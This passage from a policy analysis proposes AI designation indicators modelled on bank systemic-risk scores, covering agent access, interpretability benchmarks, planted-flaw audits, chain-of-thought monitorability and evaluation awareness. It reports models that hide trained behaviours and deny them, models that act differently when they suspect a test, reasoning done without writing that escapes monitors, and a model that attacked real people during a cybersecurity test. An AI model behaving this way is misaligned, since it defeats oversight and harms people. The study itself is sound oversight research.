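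| Measure | Research agent | Operations agent |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tools | 10 | 10 |
| Tools that change something | 0 | 6 |
| Tools with effects that are hard to undo | 0 | 3 (payments, refunds, deletions) |
| Systems the agent can change | 0 | 403 (the servers, the bank account, the supplier register and the backup store) |

The raw count gives both agents the same score, just as gross notional gives a three-month swap the same weight as a thirty-year one. The count can also change when access does not. If the developer merged the operations agent's tools for payments and refunds into one tool for sending money, its count would fall to nine.

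Developers also have a technical reason to shorten the list. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) explains that existing systems usually put every tool's full description and every result into the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. With many tools, the window can fill up before the model finishes its task. An agent that writes short programs to call the same services needs only one tool, for running code. Its tool count might fall from fifty to one while its access stays the same, much as compression shrinks a bank's notional without changing its position.

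Counting only the tools that change something separates the two agents, but it treats editing a draft and emptying a bank account as equal. Whether an action can be reversed is a better indicator of the likely damage, but that depends on circumstances as well as on the tool. A company with a second copy of its backups can recover from a deletion that would be permanent for a company without one.

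Reach, the set of systems an agent could change, says most about the possible damage, but a plain count gives one server the same weight as the bank account. For money there is a natural unit. If the operations agent can pay out €20,000 a day and someone reviews the payments every five days, the most it can lose before anyone notices is

**possible loss = daily limit × days between reviews = €20,000 × 5 = €100,000**

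For the servers, the equivalent is the work of repairing them. If each takes two hours to restore and four engineers share the work, restoring all 400 takes

**recovery time = servers × hours per server ÷ engineers = 400 × 2 ÷ 4 = 200 hours**

That is 25 working days. This figure is similar to what derivatives notional is meant to capture in the bank score, the work that a failure leaves behind. Its advantage over notional is that the retailer can lower it only by making a failure less harmful, for example by letting the agent change fewer servers or keeping better backups.

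### Surveys of published tools

Stein's study is the most detailed attempt to measure what agents can do across the whole market. It collected MCP servers published between November 2024 and February 2026 from the code-sharing site GitHub and the server directory Smithery. Stein started with 73,338 candidates and removed duplicates, entries that were not working servers, servers with no GitHub stars, and servers that did not describe their tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

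A language model then sorted the tools into those that read data (perception), those that analyse it (reasoning) and those that change something outside the agent (action). Fourteen experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model on 81% of them. They agreed with it less often, 72% of the time, on whether a tool was narrow, such as one that queries a single service, or general, such as one that controls a web browser.

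Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, but they made up only 36% of published tools. General-purpose tools made up 14% of published tools and 45% of downloads. A regulator who counted published tools would therefore find a much smaller share of action and general-purpose tools than one who counted downloads.

Stein also counted servers able to make payments, which rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The project was part of a collaboration with the Bank of England. Stein suggests financial authorities could use such counts as an early sign of where agents are starting to move money.

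Downloads are a weak measure of use, however, because someone can install a server without an agent ever calling its tools. Only 3,854 of the servers had download figures. The study also leaves out companies' private tools, which probably include many of the most consequential ones. Stein adds that the method will stop being useful if agents build their own tools on demand. Agents already help write published tools. In February 2026, 62% of new servers showed signs of AI assistance, up from 6% in January 2025.

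Two later surveys found far more tools. The AI developer Cohere (2026) recorded the tools listed for servers in seven directories in May 2026. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) identified 124,267 different servers among 368,754 listings from 17 marketplaces and extracted the tools from the servers' code.

| Survey | Servers | Tools | Tools per server |
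|---|---|---|---|
| Stein | 19,388 | 177,436 | 9.2 |
| Cohere | 123,069 | 696,291 | 5.7 |
| Tang and colleagues | 124,267 | 1,328,233 | 10.7 |

Tang and colleagues found nearly twice as many tools as Cohere, although the two surveys covered almost the same number of servers. Some of the gap may come from new tools, but differences in method probably explain much of it, since a server's code can contain tools that its directory entry does not mention. Surveys also disagree on what the tools are for. Stein classed 67% of them as software development and other IT work, while Tang and colleagues found that 85% served fields other than developer tooling.

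Tang and colleagues also grouped their tools into 58,915 capabilities, and 98.5% of the tools had at least one alternative that did a comparable job. Capabilities would be a better unit to count than tools, because five tools for sending email would count as one capability. Still, a capability such as "run a command" covers nearly everything a computer can do, and grouping tools by function can't identify which computer the agent has access to.

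### How often agents do something irreversible

None of the three surveys measures reversibility, which Stein leaves for future work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated it by having the company's model Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its programming interface. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way.

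Action tools account for 65% of downloads, but only 0.8% of calls are irreversible, which suggests that most of what agents change can be changed back, as with an edited file. The number of action tools is therefore a poor guide to possible damage. The share of irreversible calls can also mislead, because long tasks produce many calls. If one coding agent makes 9,900 file edits while 99 other agents each make a single payment, only about 1% of the calls are irreversible, although 99 of the 100 agents have done something irreversible. For designation, the total number of irreversible actions, or the money they move, would be more useful than their share.

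Claude inferred each label from only the context of a single call, and Anthropic could not tell whether some actions, such as financial trades, were real or simulated. In manual checks, the labels sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so 73% is best read as an upper limit.

### What agent developers disclose

There is little public information about how developers limit agents' access. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It has 45 fields for each agent, from its tools to the ways of stopping it, filled in from public information and correspondence with developers. The developers had four weeks to correct the entries, and only four made substantive comments. Across the 30 agents, 135 of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact had no public information. Agents for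 business use had the most gaps (66% of these fields) and chat assistants the fewest (44%).

Business agents are often the ones connected to customer records and company databases, so the least documented agents may have some of the most consequential access.

The information the Index does have shows large differences among agents. Twenty of the agents support MCP. Eight limit what their tools may do, and nine document an isolated environment that confines the agent's actions. Command-line coding agents ask for confirmation before they edit files or execute commands, while most browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as payments.

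Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that act autonomously do not. On some business platforms, a customer can't stop one agent without stopping all of them. A company using such a platform would have to shut down its customer-service agent if its payment agent malfunctioned. In banking terms, this is a resolution problem, because a simple failure becomes disruptive to contain.

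### Who holds the data

A bank holds its own contracts and has the duty to report them. With agents, several companies each hold part of the information.

| Who | What they know | What they often do not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Which tools the model requests, and with what inputs | What the credentials allow, and whether a person reviews the result |
| Platform on which businesses build agents | Which tools it offers and which its customers connect | What those customers' other systems contain |
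| Deploying company | Its accounts, permissions and spending limits | Which agents its staff have installed themselves |
| Owner of an outside system | Every change made in that system | Whether a person or an agent made the change |

The gaps are smallest when one company does nearly everything. Staufer and colleagues report that OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software of ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. For Breeze, by contrast, HubSpot provides templates that run on OpenAI's models, and its business customers configure the agents. Actions need a user's approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it.

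Even Anthropic, which runs both its models and the interface customers use to reach them, cannot reliably link separate requests into one agent's session. The developer of an openly downloadable model cannot see these requests at all. Toh and Jain point out that the creator of such a model knows nothing about the tools that others connect to later versions.

A company that deploys AI agents may not know every tool they can reach. *Detecting Shadow AI* studies agents that employees run without approval. Software for finding these agents can look for the settings files in which users list their MCP servers. The catalogue that the study evaluated covered files in each user's profile but missed servers added in the folder of a single project.

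Courts may hold whoever assembles a system responsible for it. Sun and colleagues discuss a Chinese case in which the developers of an application, AlienChat, were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the underlying model because components they had added drew out the behaviour. That seems sensible, but the AI Act's systemic-risk duties fall on the model's developer, who usually has the least information about which tools and systems an agent can access.

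The owner of an outside system could supply an independent record of an agent's use of it, as the other party to a swap does for the notional amount. A bank, for example, records every transfer. But agents are hard to recognise. Only seven of the 30 agents in the Index publish stable details that websites can use to verify them, and six use the same identification as an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT Agent was the only one to sign its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from.

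### Listed access and effective access

Even a complete list of tools and permissions can understate what an agent is able to do, because it shows the access people meant to grant, and the agent's effective access may be wider. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies, in ways Anthropic had not intended. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

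An indicator based on permissions would therefore need to be checked by experiment, just as bank supervisors test whether a bank can produce its derivatives records quickly instead of relying on the bank's claim that it can. Testers could start with the agent's access in a copy of the company's systems and record what they can reach from there. Such tests are expensive, and their results hold only until someone changes a setting, so a regulator could reasonably limit them to the largest deployments.

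### Access measures under the six tests

Access depends on how a model is deployed, but a regulator has to designate the model itself. If access meant every tool that somebody could connect, all models able to use tools would get the same score. Counting only the tools in a developer's own products would leave out the retailer's two agents. Adding up access across deployments is more informative, but it can count the same system more than once. If ten agents in one company can change the same 400 servers, the sum is 4,000. The regulator would have to count each system only once, whereas the Basel sample total counts a swap between two sample banks twice.

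Irreversible actions are easier to add up, because each happens only once and belongs to one model.

| Test | Number of tools | Type of permission | Irreversible actions | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined unit | No, since one connection can count as one tool or several | Mostly, though general-purpose tools blur the categories | Partly, because the same action may be reversible in one company only | Partly, once rules define a single system |
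| Checkable by someone else | For public tools only | Yes, with the deploying company's account settings | Partly, from the logs of developers and outside systems | Yes, but effective reach needs testing |
| Comparable across models | No | Partly | Partly, with common rules for labelling | Weakly, because companies organise their systems differently |
| Costly to lower without lowering the risk | No, merging tools is cheap | No, if one general tool can replace several | Mostly, because the actions have to stop or become reversible | Mostly, because narrower permissions limit the damage |
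| Informative beyond compute and general capability | Little | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Available when the decision is made | Only for the developer's own products | Only for known deployments | No, only after release | Only for known deployments |

Reach and irreversible actions do best on the test that derivatives notional fails most clearly, which is whether lowering the indicator also lowers the risk. A company that lowers its agent's spending limit before an assessment also reduces what the agent can lose. It could raise the limit again afterwards, so the regulator would need an average or a continuous record, as with year-end notional. A later rise in irreversible actions would be harder to hide, because it would appear in the logs of model developers and outside systems.

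A developer could also route actions so that they look reversible. For example, a payment that the bank holds for an hour before release can be cancelled in theory, but the delay gives no protection if nobody checks the payment during that hour. The labelling rules would have to account for whether anyone is likely to cancel the action, which brings back some of the judgement that makes Level 3 classifications hard to compare.

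The main weakness of every access measure is that it goes out of date. In January 2025, 47 public servers could make payments, and thirteen months later there were 34 times as many. Model developers could keep scores current by reporting irreversible actions monthly from their own logs, but only for models they host.

To measure reach, the regulator would have to ask the deploying companies. It could limit the work by asking only about large grants of access, such as permission for an agent to move more than €1 million a day or operate industrial equipment. The insurer that lets an agent settle claims might have to report, while the retailer with its €20,000 limit would not. A fixed threshold would encourage companies to split one agent's €2 million limit among four agents with €500,000 each, so the rule would need to add up the limits of all agents that run on the same model in the same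 company.

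## Measuring how much of a model's behaviour cannot be explained

The interpretability gap is the part of a model's behaviour that present methods cannot explain or predict, either from the model's internals or from its stated reasoning. It is separate from an AI agent's permissions, which show how much damage the agent could do but not why it pays one supplier and refuses another. The gap's nearest counterpart in the bank score is Level 3 assets, whose values outsiders cannot check against market prices, so they rely on the bank's estimates. When nobody can trace a model's behaviour to anything observable, outsiders similarly rely on the developer's assurance that the model will keep behaving as it did in tests.

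A bank's Level 3 assets are part of a known total, so an outsider can see, for example, that they make up €20 billion of its €3 trillion in assets. Nobody can state a comparable total for a model, because it can receive an unlimited variety of inputs. Researchers measure narrower things, such as how much of a model's internal activity a simpler description reproduces, how often auditors find a flaw that someone planted, and how much a model's written reasoning reveals about its actions.

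### Reproducing a model's internal activity

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. A single number rarely means anything on its own, probably because the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers and spreads each concept across many of them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature is a concept that a person can recognise, such as legal terminology. Write *x* for the original activations, *x̂* for the SAE's reconstruction and *x̄* for the average activation. The usual score is

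**variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) ÷ (average of ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²)**

where ‖ ‖² adds up the squared differences. Suppose one activation takes the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four tokens, and the SAE reconstructs them as 3, 4, 5 and 8. The squared errors add up to 2, while the squared distances from the average of 5 add up to 20, so the SAE explains 90% of the variance. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average.

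A related score measures performance instead of activity. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define "loss recovered" with three measurements of the model's error in predicting the next token:

**loss recovered = (error with reconstruction − error with zeros) ÷ (original error − error with zeros)**

Suppose a model's error is 2.0, rises to 2.4 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces a layer's activations, and rises to 10.0 when zeros replace them. The SAE then recovers 95% of the loss. The remaining 5% is a poor measure of how much of the model is unexplained, because a model with a layer full of zeros does so badly that almost any reasonable reconstruction gets a high score.

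An explanation can also score well and be wrong. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, so that the features each SAE learned could be compared with the true ones. In the paper's more realistic setting, four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features and the best found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were the most frequent ones.

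The same researchers then used real language models to compare ordinary SAEs with versions in which they held part of the SAE at or near random values. If the usual scores measured understanding, the partly random versions should have done much worse.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a language model can describe the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
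| How well a few features identify a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely changing features edits one fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For designation, the bias towards frequent features matters more than the average score. Suppose 20 equally strong features are active on a typical token, and a harmful feature of the same strength is active on one token in 100,000. The harmful feature accounts for about one two-millionth of the variance. An SAE that missed it would get almost the same score as one that found it, although it is the feature a regulator would most want to know about.

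### Benchmarks of interpretability methods

SAEBench tried to improve on reconstruction scores by testing more than 200 SAEs on eight measures. Some test whether a few features are enough to identify a concept such as a person's profession. Others test whether changing a feature alters one fact and leaves related ones alone, so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The Matryoshka design reconstructed activations slightly less well than its best competitors but came first on five of the eight measures in the range of settings researchers normally use. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that their measures "cannot be meaningfully combined into a single score", because any weighting would be arbitrary.

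The individual measures have problems too. Chanin (2026), who helped build the benchmark, audited six of its evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Two failed basic checks. One gave SAEs lower scores the longer they trained, and the other ranked 11 of 35 trained SAEs above a perfect SAE that Chanin had built from the known features of an artificial model.

Chanin also trained four similar SAEs three times each. Only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the four, and four of those seven were basic reconstruction measures, which partly random SAEs also do well on. On several other metrics, a different SAE scored best in each of the three training runs. Because benchmarks on real language models are so noisy, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a larger artificial benchmark with known features. The paper presents it as a lower bound, since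 an SAE design that fails on data made to suit it is unlikely to work on a real model.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compare a wider range of methods. Some of these look for a circuit, a small set of a model's components and connections that does most of the work on a task. To test a circuit, the researchers disable everything outside it, by substituting activations from a different input, and calculate

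**faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) ÷ (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing))**

Here *m* is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer that would fit the other input. If *m* is 4 for the whole model, −4 with everything disabled and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 7 ÷ 8, or 0.875. The researchers repeat this for circuits of ten sizes and report the average distance from perfect faithfulness, so 0 is the best result.

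Explanations of Llama-3.1 8B, the largest model tested, deteriorate quickly as tasks become more realistic. The figures are for the method that did best on average across models and tasks.

| Task | Distance from perfect faithfulness | Random circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Working out who received a gift in a one-line story | 0.01 | 0.74 |
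| Easier school science questions | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Harder school science questions | 0.22 | 0.74 |

A second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model stores a concept, such as the answer it has chosen. On the easier science questions, a method that used SAE features found the answer in Llama with 74% accuracy on average across layers. The same method reached 85% when applied to the raw activations.

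MIB's models are very small by current standards, and in this second part the researchers drop every question the model gets wrong. Excluding those questions makes sense for studying how a model does arithmetic, but a regulator most needs an explanation when the model does something it shouldn't.

The scores also change as methods improve, even if the models stay the same. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used MIB, in which entrants improved on the existing methods in both parts. If regulators had been using MIB's scores as an opacity indicator, the same models would have been rated less opaque within a year. This isn't unreasonable, because opacity depends on what people are able to find out, and a bank's asset also leaves Level 3 when a market for it develops. But two models' scores would be comparable only if someone measured both with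 the same methods at about the same time.

### Searching for planted flaws

An audit with a planted flaw tests investigators on a problem whose answer is already known. One group trains a model to have a hidden tendency, and another group, which doesn't know what it is, tries to find it. Anthropic ran such an exercise with four teams in 2025. Three found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could not use the model's weights or training data, did not.

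Four teams are too few to give a reliable rate, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or deferring to the user, and to deny it when asked. The agent questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of version and set of tools.

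The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it used only ordinary conversation. The best tool, in which a second model writes many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. With a tool meant to push the model towards honesty, the rate was only 22.3%. Tools that read the model's internals helped with some versions of the model, but sparse autoencoders gave little benefit with any version.

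How the researchers planted the flaw mattered even more. Half the versions learnt their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from conversations demonstrating it. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in about 85% of audits of the versions that learnt from documents. The overall average of 58.0% implies only about 31% for those that learnt from conversations.

Software engineers have long used planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. If testers find half the planted errors, they assume that they have found about half the real ones too. The same reasoning would give a total for a model:

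**estimated number of flaws = unplanted flaws found ÷ share of planted flaws found**

Suppose auditors find 12 flaws that nobody planted. If these are as easy to find as the flaws learnt from documents, the model has about 14 such flaws and the auditors have missed about two. If they are as hard to find as the flaws learnt from conversations, the model has about 38 and the auditors have missed about 26. Nobody knows whether flaws that arise in ordinary training are more like the first kind or the second, so the estimate can't yet support a legal threshold.

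AuditBench is also of limited use for designation because its main results come from copies of one model. They compare tools and ways of planting flaws, but do not show whether flaws are harder to find in some developers' models than in others. To learn that, a regulator would have to plant the same flaws in a copy of each model and give the same auditors the same time and tools. Developers would have to let outsiders retrain their models, which requires much more access than running tests.

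### What written reasoning reveals

Most leading models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before they answer or act. This text is far easier to read than activations, and developers often use a second model, called a monitor, to read it and flag problems. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

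To measure how much the reasoning reveals, testers change a model's input in a way that should affect its answer, for example by adding a hint that a professor thinks the answer is B. A monitor then reads the reasoning and judges whether the hint influenced the answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses a score that Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025:

**g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity**

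Sensitivity is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it does not flag. A monitor with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% scores 0.72, the product of the two. One that flags every answer scores 0, because its specificity is zero, and one that flags answers by coin toss scores 0.25.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a different score, taken from a benchmark called MonitorBench:

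**score = share of correct answers the monitor attributes to the hint ÷ smallest share the hint must have caused**

The score cannot exceed 1. Suppose a model answers correctly 80% of the time with the hint and 50% without it. The hint must have caused at least 30 of every 80 correct answers, or 37.5%. If the monitor attributes 30% of the correct answers to the hint, the score is 0.30 ÷ 0.375, or 0.8. A monitor that attributes every answer to the hint gets the maximum score of 1 on this measure but 0 on g-mean². *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses a third variant, which leaves out the monitor's false alarms on inputs without a hint because these hardly varied between the versions of the model it compared. All three measures are sensible for the purposes of their papers, but scores from different measures cannot be compared.

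The score also depends on the monitor. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applied the published tests of Guan and colleagues to Beam, a language model, and to a rival, GLM-5.3-Flash, with the same monitor for both. The two models matched on tests of whether the monitor could reconstruct the steps a model had taken. The report also used one set of responses to choose the test cases and another to score them, since reusing the first set would have favoured cases in which chance had exaggerated the effect of a hint. A regulator could require both the shared monitor and the separate sets of responses.

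Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use an AI rater instead of hints. The rater scores a model's reasoning for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same result). Several leading models scored highly on both when tested on difficult benchmarks in October 2025. The researchers propose the method as a check on a model's normal reasoning, alongside tougher tests.

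Coverage may already be harder to take for granted. AISI measured how difficult a maths problem a model could solve without writing down any working, judging difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while previous models had reached 6 minutes at most. The more work a model can do without writing, the less a reader can rule out from what it writes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these tests, conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

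This measure would probably suit a regulator better than the scores based on hints, because it needs no monitor, has a unit a layperson can understand and reflects the model more than the method. It covers only mathematics, though, and a model might be able to do far more or far less unwritten work on other tasks.

Readable reasoning can also mislead. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people, so its stated beliefs were a poor guide to what it would do.

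### Models that suspect a test

When nobody can explain a model's behaviour from its internals or its reasoning, a regulator has to rely on how the model behaves in tests. That evidence is useful only if the model behaves in much the same way outside the tests.

Anthropic has published one of the few estimates of how often a test affects a model's choices. For each transcript of an automated audit, an investigator with interpretability tools examined the model's internal state, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped something it did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on LessWrong, collects the figures:

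| Model | Share of audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures probably understate how often the models suspected a test, because a score of 2 to 5 includes transcripts in which the suspicion had no effect. They also depend on interpretability tools, so an error in reading the models' internals would cause an error in the estimate of how far to trust their behaviour.

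As cheema points out, Anthropic did not estimate how the suspicion changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, and without that estimate a regulator cannot correct the test results. Suppose auditors see a harmful action in 2% of transcripts, and suspicion shaped the model's choices in 43% of them. If all the harmful actions occurred in the other 57%, the rate there is 2 ÷ 57, or 3.5%. If they all occurred in the 43%, the rate in the other 57% is zero. So even if those other transcripts resembled real use exactly, the rate in ordinary use could be anywhere from zero to 3.5%.

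A model does not necessarily behave better when it suspects a test. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model used the idea that people were simulated to justify attacking them. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows that it suspected a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

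The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes among its priorities evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Until those exist, a regulator could at least require developers to publish, with every behavioural result, how often the model suspected a test and an estimate of how much this affected the result.

### Why there is no single figure

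A regulator could remove some of the differences between these measurements by using the same monitor, planted flaws and team of auditors for every model. It would have to update these as methods improved and then measure all the models again, much as the Basel Committee recalculates its sample totals every year. This would be expensive but feasible for the few dozen models that might qualify for designation.

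Choosing the total to measure against is harder. Variance explained is measured on the activations in one layer, faithfulness on one task, and an audit covers only the flaws that someone thought to plant. A model might score 90% on all three without anyone knowing how much of its overall behaviour had been explained. A regulator could define a total by listing the behaviours it cares about, such as moving money or looking for security flaws, and weighting them. The result would depend heavily on that list, and behaviour left off it would not count as unexplained.

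An indicator that counts unexplained actions gives developers an incentive to examine fewer actions. Suppose one developer examines 10,000 of its model's actions and finds 40 that it can't explain, while another examines 1,000 and finds four. The first developer's score is ten times the second's, although the rates are identical. Using the rate removes this difference, but a developer could still lower its rate by examining only routine work.

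The incentive reverses if the regulator treats all behaviour as unexplained until someone produces evidence. A developer that searched less would then have a larger gap. Fair-value rules are similar, because an asset without market evidence stays in Level 3 even if the bank has barely looked for any.

### A graded scale of evidence

The fair-value hierarchy is itself a graded scale. Accountants first grade the evidence for each asset's value, and only then does the Basel Committee add up the euros in the lowest grade. For AI, the grading is possible now and the adding up isn't. A regulator could therefore grade the evidence for each kind of behaviour it cares about, for example like this:

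| Grade | Evidence available |
|---|---|
| 0 | Only the developer's own behavioural tests |
| 1 | Outsiders have repeated the tests and measured how often the model suspected one |
| 2 | In addition, the regulator's monitor can tell from the written reasoning what influenced the model, at a stated rate |
| 3 | In addition, independent auditors found most of the planted flaws, and the developer's forecasts matched operators' logs |

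A model might have grade 2 for settling insurance claims and grade 0 for finding security flaws, and the regulator would know which to ask about. The grades need not be added into a total, and they would keep their meaning if a better monitor replaced the old one. A developer can improve a grade only by producing evidence, so it gains nothing by searching less.

There are good arguments for a number, though. A four-grade scale hides gradual change. If AISI had only graded models, the rise from 6 to 40 minutes of unwritten reasoning might not have changed any model's grade. Leading models may also all get the same grade, just as all 64 banks passed the 2026 resolution plan reviews, and the grades would then not help rank them. Reviewers would also disagree at the boundaries, for instance over what counts as "most" of the planted flaws, though a fixed percentage would settle that.

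On balance, the grades are the better basis for designation at present, because a single percentage would suggest a precision that no method has. The numbers are still worth publishing alongside the grades, because even a score that can't be used to compare two developers' models can show that one developer's models are becoming harder to understand, if the developer keeps using the same method.

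### The six tests applied to the interpretability gap

| Test | Share of activity explained | Audits with planted flaws | Written-reasoning scores | Graded scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined unit | For the formula, but not for the total | Yes, auditors find a flaw or they don't | Yes, but there are several rival definitions | Weakly, unless the boundaries are numerical |
| Checkable by someone else | Yes, with access to the model's internals | Yes, if an outsider plants the flaws | Yes, with access to the full reasoning | Mostly, above grade 0 |
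| Comparable across models | No, it depends on the SAE and the layer | Only with the same flaws, auditors and tools | Only with the same monitor and tasks | Partly |
| Costly to lower without lowering the risk | No, partly random SAEs do almost as well | Mostly, if the regulator runs the audit | Partly, since a developer could train its model for the test | Mostly, because it takes evidence to improve a grade |
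| Informative beyond compute and general capability | Unknown | Probably | Unclear | Probably |
| Available when the decision is made | Yes | Yes, if auditors get early access | Yes | Grades 0 to 2 only |

Reconstruction scores take the least computation to produce. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their sparse autoencoders in about 12 hours on a single chip, though each covered only one layer of a small model. Reconstruction scores also do worst on the most important tests, since a score can be high when the explanation is wrong.

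It is not yet known whether any of these measures adds to a measure of general capability. Unwritten reasoning and suspicion of tests have both increased as models have become more capable, so they might track capability closely. Even so, they would help a regulator judge how far to trust the other evidence about the model, which compute does not do. Two developers with equally capable models could also differ widely in how much evidence they have gathered, and the graded scale would record this difference.

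The highest grade cannot be given on the day of release, because it requires comparing the developer's forecasts with operators' logs from after release. Under the 3 ÷ *n* rule, confirming a forecast of one harmful action in 10,000 tasks would take about 30,000 logged tasks with no harmful actions. A widely used model might complete that many tasks within hours, but somebody would still have to identify any harmful actions in the logs.

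## Combining AI indicators into a designation score

Unattended hours, irreversible actions and grades of evidence have no common unit. The three complexity indicators for banks are all in euros, but the Basel Committee averages each bank's shares of the sample totals instead of adding the amounts. Shares have no unit, so a regulator could do the same for AI models if every indicator were an amount that can be summed across models.

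The interpretability gap is difficult to include in a score because percentages of unexplained behaviour cannot be meaningfully added. The nearest equivalent to a sum of Level 3 assets is the number of actions a model takes in areas where the only evidence about its behaviour is the developer's own tests (grade 0 on the scale proposed earlier). Counting these actions would be hard, but the following example assumes that developers can do it.

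### Three invented models

The sample consists of three invented models with invented figures. The laboratory model runs long simulations in a sealed environment and cannot change anything outside it. The office model pays invoices and maintains servers for companies. The shopping model places orders for consumers, who usually watch it do so.

| Model | Unattended hours, millions a month | Irreversible actions, millions a month | Grade 0 actions, millions a month |
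|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| Office | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Shopping | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Sample total | 100 | 50 | 200 |

Each model's score is the average of its three shares, in percent. For the office model:

**score = (20 ÷ 100 + 30 ÷ 50 + 50 ÷ 200) ÷ 3 = 35%**

The laboratory model scores 40 and the shopping model 25. With a cut-off of 30, the regulator designates the laboratory and office models.

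A year later, the office model's amounts have doubled and the other two models' amounts have quadrupled. This is not an extreme assumption, since the longest time horizon now grows about tenfold a year. The regulator can divide the new amounts by the new totals, as in the Basel formula, or by the first year's totals, which then work like the fixed coefficients of method 2.

| Model | First year | Second year, new totals | Second year, first-year totals |
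|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 40 | 45 | 160 |
| Office | 35 | 23 | 70 |
| Shopping | 25 | 32 | 100 |

With new totals, the office model drops off the list because its rivals grew faster, even though its irreversible actions doubled from 30 million to 60 million a month. If all three models had quadrupled, no score would have changed. With first-year totals, all three are far above the cut-off. The shopping model needed to grow by only a fifth to reach the cut-off, which takes about seven weeks at this pace.

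Training compute already shows the second problem. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cited an estimate of about 30 public models above 10^25 operations in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. It also considered a relative rule, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. The median forecast for that rule was steady at 14 to 16 new models a year, or about 60 over four years. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months.

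The AI Act uses both approaches. Article 51 contains the fixed number, while Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues say the relative definition creates a "moving target problem", because a model can lose its classification when stronger models appear, even if its risks and uses stay the same.

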